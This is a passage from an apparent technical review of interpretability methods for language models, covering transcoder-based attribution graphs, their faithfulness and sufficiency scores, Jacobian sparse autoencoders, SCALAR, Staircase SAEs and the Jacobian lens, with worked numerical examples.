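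Knowing the order of computation rules out an edge from $w$ back to $v$, but not a false edge from $v$ to $w$. Comparing clean and corrupted prompts doesn't rule out the false edge either, because changing the subject changes all three nodes together.

Yin and colleagues describe the regression as a stand-in for the model's real computation, meant to find which components depend on which, and warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They acknowledge that the SAEs' reconstruction errors and the residual stream can carry influences that the regression leaves out. They argue, correctly, that the penalty removes weak dependencies whether these are real or come from an omitted cause, but a strong false dependency, like the one between $v$ and $w$, survives it.

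Regression could still be a useful first step. A researcher could use CircuitLasso to propose a few hundred edges, then test each one by changing what the downstream feature receives from the upstream one in the language model itself. In the example, this test would show that the edge is false, because $w$ would not change.

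## Attribution graphs built from transcoders

CircuitLasso infers edges from observed activations, and Marks and colleagues estimated theirs with gradients. Both methods give approximate edges because nonlinear steps lie between one set of SAE features and the next. A transcoder replaces the nonlinear step in a feed-forward layer. If an experimenter also holds attention and normalisation fixed, each feature influences later ones only through multiplication and addition, so the experimenter can compute the edges exactly. Researchers call the resulting graph for one prompt an attribution graph. Its edge weights are exact for a substitute model, so the main question is whether the original model works the same way.

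### Replacing the feed-forward layers

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Each transcoder replaced one feed-forward layer, so the weight of an edge between two features is the upstream feature's activation on the given input multiplied by how well the direction it writes matches the direction the downstream feature reads. The second factor is the same for every input.

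Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) instead. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

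JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

CLTs shorten the paths in attribution graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders for separate layers gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the CLT graph doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, as they do in the longer graph. If they also do so in the original model, the CLT graph misrepresents its mechanism.

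The largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the CLT replaced every feed-forward layer of the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original model predicted the right token, but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a graph of the substitute model would often explain an answer that the original model did not give.

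### Freezing one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, the divisors in its normalisation steps and the output of every feed-forward layer.
2. Replace each feed-forward output with the CLT's reconstruction.
3. Add the difference between the two as a constant error term, separately for every layer and token.
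4. Keep the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.

This model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on the given input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the exact match holds only for that input, because the error terms were computed for it.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The weight of the edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

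$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t} ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian that carries a change at layer $\ell$ forward to layer $\ell_t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and writes $(1, 0)$ to layer 3 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ to layer 4. The feature $t$ is at the same token in layer 5 and reads the direction $(0.6, 0.4)$. If nothing alters the vectors on the way, the sum is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$ and the edge has a weight of 2.2. If $t$ also receives 1.5 from a token embedding and −0.7 from an error term, its value before the threshold is exactly 3.0.

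Without the factor $a_s$ and the paths through attention, the same calculation gives a weight that applies to every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these general weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often their features are active together made them easier to interpret, but the result depended heavily on those statistics.

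Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, which they developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The library computes all of a feature's incoming edges with one backward pass. It supports both kinds of transcoder, handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and needs only one prompt, without a counterfactual prompt for comparison. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. A user can instead trace the difference between two logits, such as those for "are" and "is" after the paper's example prompt, "The keys on the cabinet".

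Freezing attention, as RelP also does, means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of features that mark the correct option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Newer graphs by the research group OpenMOSS address this limitation by including sparse attention features as nodes and tracing what made the model attend to a particular token. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, now supports these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

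### The replacement score and the graph completeness score

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path that starts there is unexplained. Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calls them sufficiency metrics.

Both scores use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the weights of each node's incoming edges add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. The graph completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of the output's input that can be traced back to tokens through features alone. Both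 scores are ideally 1, whereas the completeness score that Marks and colleagues use is ideally 0.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% from a token and 40% from another error node. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9. Graph completeness is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.9} = 0.76,$$

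and the replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it, graph completeness is 0.8 whatever the length, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. This may explain much of the CLTs' advantage. On one example prompt, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders had almost the same graph completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

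*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a graph completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance in the layers' outputs, so high graph completeness does not require a very accurate reconstruction.

The graph that a person reads usually scores lower than the full one. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the software removes those with little influence, and the scores count the removed nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27.

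Neither score shows that the original model works the same way as the local replacement model, because both are computed entirely from the replacement. If a transcoder reproduced every feed-forward output perfectly by a different method, there would be no error and both scores would be 1. As Shabalin and Piotrowski note, using all of the model's own neurons also gives a replacement score of 1, although nobody could read a graph that large. Frozen attention doesn't lower the scores either, so a graph can score well and still omit the most important step.

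The scores also don't always improve when other measures of quality do. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B that can use more features in layers that are hard to reconstruct. The unexplained variance was 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for the usual JumpReLU design, and both graph scores improved. But in a 2025 report by researchers from five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, adding a direct linear connection to each GPT-2 transcoder reduced the reconstruction error without a clear gain in replacement score. The report also describes training GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's output distribution. This brought their output closer to the model's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

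### Checking the graph in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the extent to which the original model uses the mechanisms in the graph. They test it by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened while the paths for size stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

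These case studies are lenient tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they set them to negative values instead. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

They also ran two more systematic tests on the 18-layer model. In one, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph. However, some agreement is built in, because the direct effect of one feature on another is linear once attention is frozen, and the researchers froze attention in the original model too. They point out that the informative part of an intervention is the later effect, when the second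 feature affects a third.

The other test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Their directions agreed less with each further layer, and their sizes diverged even more. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A single edge in an attribution graph is therefore better supported than a long chain of edges, although people usually make the graph to explain a chain.

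### A comparison with a known circuit

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied in GPT-2 small in 2023. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and the model should continue with a number above 11. The 2023 study found that certain feed-forward neurons raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

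The interpretability company trained a CLT with about 590,000 features. It built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the 16 features with the strongest direct effect on each of the ten most likely tokens. It then changed the year in the prompt about 100 times and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible answer.

Many features were clearly relevant, but they differed from the neurons. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Some features were very narrow, such as one that affected the answer only when the year ended in a number from 6 to 14, and another only when it ended in 11. These narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table more than a general comparison. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd years, and in ordinary text it was active just before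 the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The differences do not prove that the CLT is unfaithful. Goodfire selected its features using one prompt, while the earlier study combined many, so narrow features for the year 1711 were likely to appear. Summing a CLT feature's writes to all later layers may also misjudge its effect, because the calculation was designed for neurons, which write only once. Intervening on the features in GPT-2 itself would make the comparison more decisive.

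The report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce describes a similar pattern in how models add numbers. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, while attribution graphs show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders may "shatter" a continuous structure into many separate features. The lookup features can be correct for each sum and still obscure the general method.

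### The same output from a different mechanism

In an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a strange feature comes from the model or the transcoder. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, removes this uncertainty with a tiny network whose mechanism is known. It computes the absolute value of each number in a vector with two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

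When the training data consisted of random sparse vectors, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons as its features. When Olah made 5% of the vectors copies of $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, the transcoder learned an additional feature that detected $p$ and wrote $p$ to the output, and its features for the first three numbers shifted to be inactive on $p$. The output was still correct, but the original network does not treat $p$ specially.

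The sparsity penalty causes this because the faithful solution needs three active features for $p$, while the memorised one needs only one. The problem grew with more repetition and with a stronger penalty.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes that value to each of the first three outputs. On $p$ the result is $(1, 1, 1)$, as it should be. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the original network gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$ but the transcoder gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Their Jacobians at $p$, for these three numbers, are

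$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take too much computation, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results is enough on average. In the toy model, this eliminated the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

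A transcoder could partly get around Jacobian matching by learning barely active features with large weights, which would change the Jacobian but add little to a penalty on the size of activations. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other things, which a good transcoder should leave out. Olah presents these points as preliminary. The toy model proves that a transcoder can get the right output in the wrong way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

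### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the Jacobian comparison to real models as a test, without adding it to the training loss. They first noticed that attribution graphs built from transcoders and from neurons often contained nearly the same nodes. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7.

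They found such features in 13 open-source transcoders. The table shows some of their results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model and transcoder | Share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,000 features | 16.2% | 59.2% |
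| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size in the Gemma family because larger models have more neurons but their transcoders have the same width. Neuron features are rare in early layers.

The share of neuron features also depends on the training method. The researchers trained their own transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which kept the 64 strongest features per token. In these, neuron features made up only 13–25% of activations. The high shares in the table therefore partly reflect the choice of public transcoders.

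To compare Jacobians, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. The two matrices in the toy example have a similarity of 0.58. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the feed-forward layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Most layers showed the same pattern.

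This suggests that the other features improve the reconstruction without responding to very small changes the way the layer does. But the test favours neuron features, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, and a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. Olah's argument about superposition also applies, since a useful feature spread over many neurons need not match the Jacobian closely. The researchers did not test whether larger interventions gave the same result.

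They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times as large had only about twice as many stable features. The number of stable features was close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately. Many of the unstable features had also stayed close to their random starting directions during training, which suggests that their directions were somewhat arbitrary.

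Even so, more than half of the stable features in the largest dictionary were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a substantial number of stable features of this kind in JumpReLU transcoders. They did not work out what these features represent.

### Which makes the better replacement?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from neurons by keeping only the strongest activations at each token. The results depend on the test:

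| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing a layer's output | Transcoders better |
| Recognising specific two-word phrases | Transcoders better |
| KL divergence from the original model | Neurons better, after a trained correction |
| 113 text classification tasks | Neurons as good or better |
| Replacement score with 10–100 active units | Gemma Scope transcoders better than neurons, TopK transcoders not |

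Without the correction, the pruned layer in Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the output worse than a constant would, and the KL divergence was high. The correction is a linear map trained to adjust the pruned output, using a loss that combines reconstruction error and KL divergence. With it, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model tested, though their reconstruction error was still higher.

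They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the neurons' correction was trained partly on the score used to compare the two methods, and the transcoders had no such correction. In the GPT-2 experiment, training on KL divergence considerably improved transcoders too. A fairer comparison would give both the same additional training.

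Two case studies show why the choice between neurons and transcoders may depend on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the transcoder features with strong effects on addition were nearly all copies of neurons already identified in earlier research. Ablating the contributions of these features reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. But when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the active neurons each responded to several unrelated things. The transcoder combined two to four of them into features that responded only to red, which made that part of the graph easier to read than the neurons.

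## Jacobian sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

Olah proposed comparing Jacobians to check whether a transcoder responds to its input as the original layer does. Two other methods use Jacobians to choose the features. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) are pairs of SAEs that learn features with few connections across a single feed-forward layer. The Jacobian lens is a method for finding directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. JSAEs use the derivatives at each token to train a dictionary, whereas the lens averages derivatives over many texts and needs no training.

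### Penalising connections

An ordinary SAE limits how many features are active, but not how many of them influence each downstream feature. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to computer code, where a person can follow a function with 5 arguments but can hardly follow one with 32,000, even if every argument is clearly named.

They train one SAE on the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer $f$ and another on its output $y$. Both are TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients at each token. The path from input features to output features is

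$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k .$$

From right to left, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input coefficients, $d_x$ decodes them into an activation, $f$ is the layer itself, and $e_y$ encodes the result into output features. The entry $J_{ij}$ of the Jacobian of $f_s$ tells how fast output feature $i$ changes with input feature $j$. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \lvert J_{ij} \rvert ,$$

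where MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 0$, this trains two ordinary TopK SAEs.

For example, suppose a layer passes two numbers through unchanged and the input features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The output SAE could use the same two directions, or it could use $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both choices can reconstruct every output, but the Jacobians are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

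The absolute values of the entries add up to 2 in the left-hand matrix and 2.8 in the right-hand one, so the penalty favours the dictionary with two connections over the one with four.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries, far too many to compute at every training step. But at most $k^2$ of them are nonzero, or 1,024 for the usual $k = 32$. Only $k$ output features are active, and a tiny change in the input leaves the others at zero. On the input side, $\tau_k$ discards a tiny increase in an inactive feature, so the derivative with respect to that feature is also zero. Without $\tau_k$, this derivative could be nonzero, but it would describe a state with $k + 1$ active features, which the input SAE can never produce.

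Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for these entries, which avoids running a separate backward pass for each output feature:

$$J_{\text{active}} = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_2\, \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(z))\, W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec}} .$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layer's own weight matrices, $\phi'(z)$ is the slope of its nonlinear function at each neuron, and the two SAE matrices contain only the active features. With the penalty, training a pair of JSAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, about 9% longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each. The formula applies to feed-forward layers like those in GPT-2. Gated layers like Llama's would need an extended version, which the researchers expect to be fairly easy to derive.

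### What the penalty buys and what it costs

The Jacobian entries for active features become small but never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.01. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, JSAEs had far fewer large entries than ordinary SAEs. With $\lambda$ at about 0.5, replacing the activations with JSAE reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than replacing them with ordinary SAE reconstructions. Larger penalties did more damage, almost all of it in the output SAE.

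JSAE features were about as easy to interpret as ordinary SAE features, with very similar scores on an automatic test. In this test, one language model described a feature from the text that activated it most strongly, and another used the description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens. But these scores only concern individual features, whereas JSAEs are meant to clarify the connections between features. The researchers found the most strongly connected pairs generally interpretable, but they consider this a subtle problem and leave a proper study to future work.

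They also trained both kinds of SAE on a transformer whose weights they had reset to random values. With either kind, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained model, and the penalty made a larger relative difference in that model. Sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the model learned, whereas ordinary SAEs get about the same interpretability scores on trained and random models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model relies on any particular connection.

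Sparsely connected transcoders are an alternative that sets most connections between features to exactly zero, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold below which an edge no longer counts.

### When a small derivative hides a large effect

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but ablating a feature is usually a large change. To see how much this matters, Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature at a time and recorded the response of one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% of the responses were linear, 10% were flat up to some point and then jumped to a line, and 2% had another shape. In Pythia-410M, they also subtracted 1 from input features, whose median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature.

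Most of the failures came from jumps in an output feature's value, which cause the same flat-gradient problem as in attribution patching. If an output feature is 3 whenever the input feature is above 2 and otherwise 0, the slope at 2.5 is zero, yet subtracting 1 from the input feature turns the output feature off. TopK can cause such jumps because an output feature drops to zero when another one pushes it out of the top $k$.

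Roughly 2% of the pairs had a derivative near zero but a large effect. With 1,024 pairs at each token, that is about 20 missing edges, which could be a lot for a graph that is supposed to have few. The sample of response shapes also includes only pairs in which both features were already active, so it leaves out output features that become active only after the change.

Even when an output feature responds in a straight line to each input feature alone, the derivatives may not accurately predict the effect of changing several at once. For example, an output feature might be the product of two input features with the values 2 and 3. The derivatives correctly predict that removing either input lowers the output by 6. If we remove both, they predict a fall of 12, but the output falls by only 6. Tests of faithfulness remove thousands of features together, so the 97.7% doesn't measure how well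 the Jacobian would predict their results.

### SCALAR: cutting the edges

Where Marks and colleagues ablated nodes, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, cut individual edges between two SAEs while the model is running:

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each feature in the earlier SAE affects each feature in the later one, and rank the edges by this estimate.
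2. Keep the $n$ strongest edges. For each later feature, set every earlier feature without an edge to it to zero, run the part of the model in between, and record only that later feature.
3. Combine the recorded values, run the rest of the model, and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output.
4. Repeat this for 35 values of $n$ and compute the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$.

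This area is the absolute score. The relative score divides it by the number of possible edges. Lower scores are better on both. The test uses ordinary text rather than a particular task, so it measures how compact the connections are, not whether they explain a behaviour.

The main experiments use a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters and four layers, which Fillingham and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. Each ordinary SAE has 512 features, so a pair has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges. Here are the absolute scores across each feed-forward layer:

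| Layer | TopK SAEs | JSAEs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 6,860 | 7 times as high |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 25% lower |
| 2 | 156,900 | 141,600 | 10% lower |
| 3 | 134,700 | 153,600 | 14% higher |

JSAEs do better in the two middle layers and worse in the outer two. The paper reports an overall improvement of 8.54% from summing the scores over all layers, but the sums in this table are about 348,100 and 344,000, an improvement of only 1.2%. If layers 0 and 3 kept their TopK SAEs, the total would improve by about 8.3%, which may explain the published figure.

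Even the gains in the middle layers are somewhat uncertain. For each layer, Fillingham and colleagues tried 12 penalty strengths and reported the best-scoring one, which favours JSAEs. In layer 2, the gain is 15,300, but each of the two scores compared has an uncertainty of about 6,000. If their errors are independent, the gain is less than twice the combined uncertainty.

This area, like those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives little weight to small circuits, because circuits with up to 1,024 edges take up 0.4% of the horizontal axis. In the largest circuits, a high KL divergence may come from poor reconstruction rather than dense connections.

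A variant of the score separates these two causes by comparing the cut circuit with a model that runs on the SAEs' reconstructions. In layer 2, the strongest penalty lowered this variant by 91%, from 102,700 to 9,500, but raised the standard score from 156,900 to 402,700, because it made the connections much sparser and the reconstruction much worse. In layer 3, the variant got worse at every penalty strength. A good result on the variant alone would mean little, because a later SAE whose features never became active would score a perfect 0.

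### Staircase SAEs

JSAEs can't yet cover a whole transformer block, because storing the full Jacobian of attention in GPT-2 small would take over two terabytes. Fillingham and colleagues therefore propose Staircase SAEs, which share features between layers instead of using a Jacobian penalty.

Much of the residual stream passes through a block unchanged. If two SAEs learn their dictionaries separately, they may divide the same information differently, and one feature may need edges to several others. In the staircase design, the first SAE has one chunk of features, the next has that chunk and a new one, and so on. A chunk's weights are the same in every layer, but each SAE has its own biases and can turn off unneeded features. Between 55% and 75% of the active features in a layer came from earlier chunks, so the SAEs did reuse earlier features.

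The results across whole transformer blocks depend on whether one uses the absolute or the relative score. The last column shows how much the extra edges alone would have lowered the relative score if the absolute score had stayed the same.

| Block | Possible edges, compared with TopK | Absolute score | Relative score | Relative score from extra edges alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7.0% lower | 53.5% lower | 50.0% lower |
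| 1 | 6 times | 64.5% higher | 72.6% lower | 83.3% lower |
| 2 | 12 times | 107.4% higher | 82.8% lower | 91.7% lower |
| 3 | 20 times | 125.5% higher | 88.8% lower | 95.0% lower |

Over all blocks, the absolute score is 29% worse and the relative score 63% better. Fillingham and colleagues prefer the relative score because staircase pairs have more possible edges, though they warn that inactive features can inflate it. Both curves stop at 262,144 edges, so padding an ordinary SAE with features that never activate would leave its absolute score unchanged and improve its relative score by the amount in the table's last column. In blocks 1 to 3, this would have improved the relative score more than the staircase design did.

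Across feed-forward blocks alone, the staircase design improved the absolute score by 19%, but only block 0 benefited. In three layers of GPT-2 small, staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 38.7% over TopK SAEs, but the researchers did not test JSAEs there. In a blinded comparison of GPT-2 features, human raters preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the staircase feature 342 times, so sharing features doesn't seem to make them harder to interpret.

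### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no dictionary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several Claude models. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right],$$

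where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The average covers the same token and all later ones, in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. The result ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say each token. Each token also has a direction at layer $\ell$, called its lens vector, which is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$.

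Averaging makes the lens very different from the gradients people use to find circuits. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every text, and another raises the logit of "are" by 5 in one text out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.05, but attribution patching on that one text would rank the "are" direction far higher.

The natural comparisons for the Jacobian lens are two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to the intermediate activation, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that predicts the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, the intermediate step is "spider" when the model has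 to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate step higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including multi-step questions like this one.

On those questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but Gurnee and colleagues count this in its favour because the tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps before it.

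Editing activations along these directions can also change the model's answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps worked on 54% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To test whether lens vectors matter more than other directions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations on prompts that imply the concept. They then approximated this vector with 25 lens vectors. The approximation explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping the approximation changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens vectors at their normal values. This is good evidence that the model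 uses these directions to answer such questions.

### Lens vectors against SAE features

Gurnee and colleagues also used SAE features to find out what the lens covers. For each feature, they measured whether its effect through the lens is concentrated on a few tokens. This was true of at most about 15% of the dictionary once they excluded features that simply promote the next word. Many of the others handle grammar or formatting, such as tracking the loop variable in code.

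In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer amplifies lens vectors by up to about 10 times as much as random directions, which suggests that many later components read them. But early in this range, the amplification is even stronger for the 1% of SAE features most closely aligned with the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these features capture the model's own representations better than lens vectors, which can only stand for single tokens.

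These comparisons don't build rival circuits from lens vectors and SAE features for the same task. For subject-verb agreement, the other results suggest that lens vectors would do badly in most layers. Sparse combinations of them explain no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so a circuit of lens vectors would need a large error term or lose most of the information. Ablating the ten strongest lens vectors at each token over a wide range of layers hardly affected the model's judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. When the model continued a passage whose next clause was plural, the lens showed the name of that property at few or no positions unless a question had asked for it. The last layers would be a trivial exception, because the lens vectors for "are" and "is" almost directly set the two logits that the test compares.

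### What the averaging favours

A mathematical account from October 2026 helps explain why grammar might escape the lens. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of any direction $v$ in the averaged matrix is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect of a small push along $v$. Lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect is the same on every later token, and context coherence $\rho_c$ is 1 if it is the same in every text. Both are lower if effects cancel.

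Suppose a push changes an output by +4 and +2 at the next two tokens of one text, and by −4 and +2 in another. The average size of these changes is $a = 3$. Averaging within each text gives +3 and −1, which have an average size of 2, so $\rho_\tau = 2/3$. Averaging +3 and −1 gives +1, so $\rho_c = 1/2$. The product is $3 \times 2/3 \times 1/2 = 1$, a third of the average size of the original changes.

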